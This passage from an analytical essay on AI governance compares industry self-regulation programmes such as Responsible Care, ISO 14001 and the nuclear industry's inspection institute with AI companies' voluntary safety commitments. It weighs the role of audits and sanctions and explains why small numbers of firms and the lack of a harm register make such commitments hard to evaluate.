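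The transparency index and the AI Safety Index have a correlation of 0.79, higher than that between any two ESG raters, but it is based on only eight companies. The ESG findings are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the Global Compact study, because that study used only one of the six raters.

### Audits and sanctions

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason to protect a member, but they need enough information to judge it. The researchers contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to inspect its own plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown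 in one case.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly argues that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially (often through third parties), and have a forum for changing the rules.

| Programme | Outside check | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
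| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| UN Global Compact | None | Removal for not filing reports | More policies, but no fewer problems |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audit for certified plants | Weak | Less time in breach of the law and lower emissions |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Industry inspectors, with a regulator behind them | The regulator can close a plant | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |

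Outside audits may explain the results in this table. Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits explain the success of ISO 14001, and the managers and officials they interviewed agreed, but the study did not test this directly. Responsible Care provided a better test in 2005, when it made outside certification compulsory.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of the new certification rule. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A 2013 draft of the emissions study had more favorable results, which Berliner and Prakash cited as evidence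 that members began to pollute less than non-members once certification started, but the published version does not support that claim.

An audit requirement alone was not enough to make Responsible Care effective. This may be partly because its codes concerned procedures, so a plant could pass while polluting as much as before. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ISO 14001 also certifies procedures and seems to have worked. The studies also measured different outcomes. An audit of how a plant manages its legal duties may well help it obey the law without making it much cleaner.

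AI companies' commitments differ widely on these features. California's SB 53 is included for comparison, although it is a law.

| Instrument | Who checks | Sanction | What the text makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | None | A report on each significant new model |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody named | None | A safety framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum, when a company joins | Unknown to outsiders | Guidelines on risk |
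| G7 reporting | Nobody | None | Answers to a questionnaire |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Little beyond what the Act requires of everyone |
| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor the company hires | None in law | Almost nothing |
| California's SB 53 | The state | Up to $1 million per violation | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |

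The EU code comes closest to the nuclear model, because a regulator receives detailed information and can act on it. Signing the code could become a good sign that a company manages risk properly but still reveal little about how much the company tells the public. By contrast, the Seoul and first White House commitments promise public documents, but nobody checks them. Of the instruments in the table, only SB 53 combines public documents with an outside authority and a penalty.

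The 2026 accord adds an auditor but no regulator to back it, so it is more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like the nuclear institute. It could still work better than Responsible Care did if the auditors examined how models behave as well as whether companies follow their procedures, and if the companies published the findings.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difference is the number of companies. The gap King and Lenox found between members' yearly improvement and their peers' was about 0.11 standard deviations. A simple one-off comparison would need roughly 1,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The 2025 transparency index includes eight signatories of the EU code and five non-signatories, so a gap would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations, or nearly 40 points, to have the same chance of being detected. The actual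 gap was 11 points. Signing could therefore make a worthwhile difference in AI that an index this small would not reliably detect.

A small industry may still find it easier to regulate itself. Each large AI developer suffers if another causes a disaster, and a few companies can watch one another more easily than hundreds can. The nuclear institute also had few members, but King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers compete hard, and several have safety frameworks that take their competitors' behaviour into account.

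Factories also change more slowly than AI models. A chemical plant often makes similar products for years, so researchers can compare it before and after it joins a programme. That comparison is much harder for an AI developer, which may replace its flagship model between two editions of an index.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no agreed measure of harm. American factories must report their toxic releases by weight, whether or not they belong to any programme, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent register. Researchers have to judge developers largely by documents the developers chose to publish, so they can test whether signatories write more but not whether they cause less harm. SB 53's incident reports could provide only a small part of such a register, because the law defines incidents narrowly.
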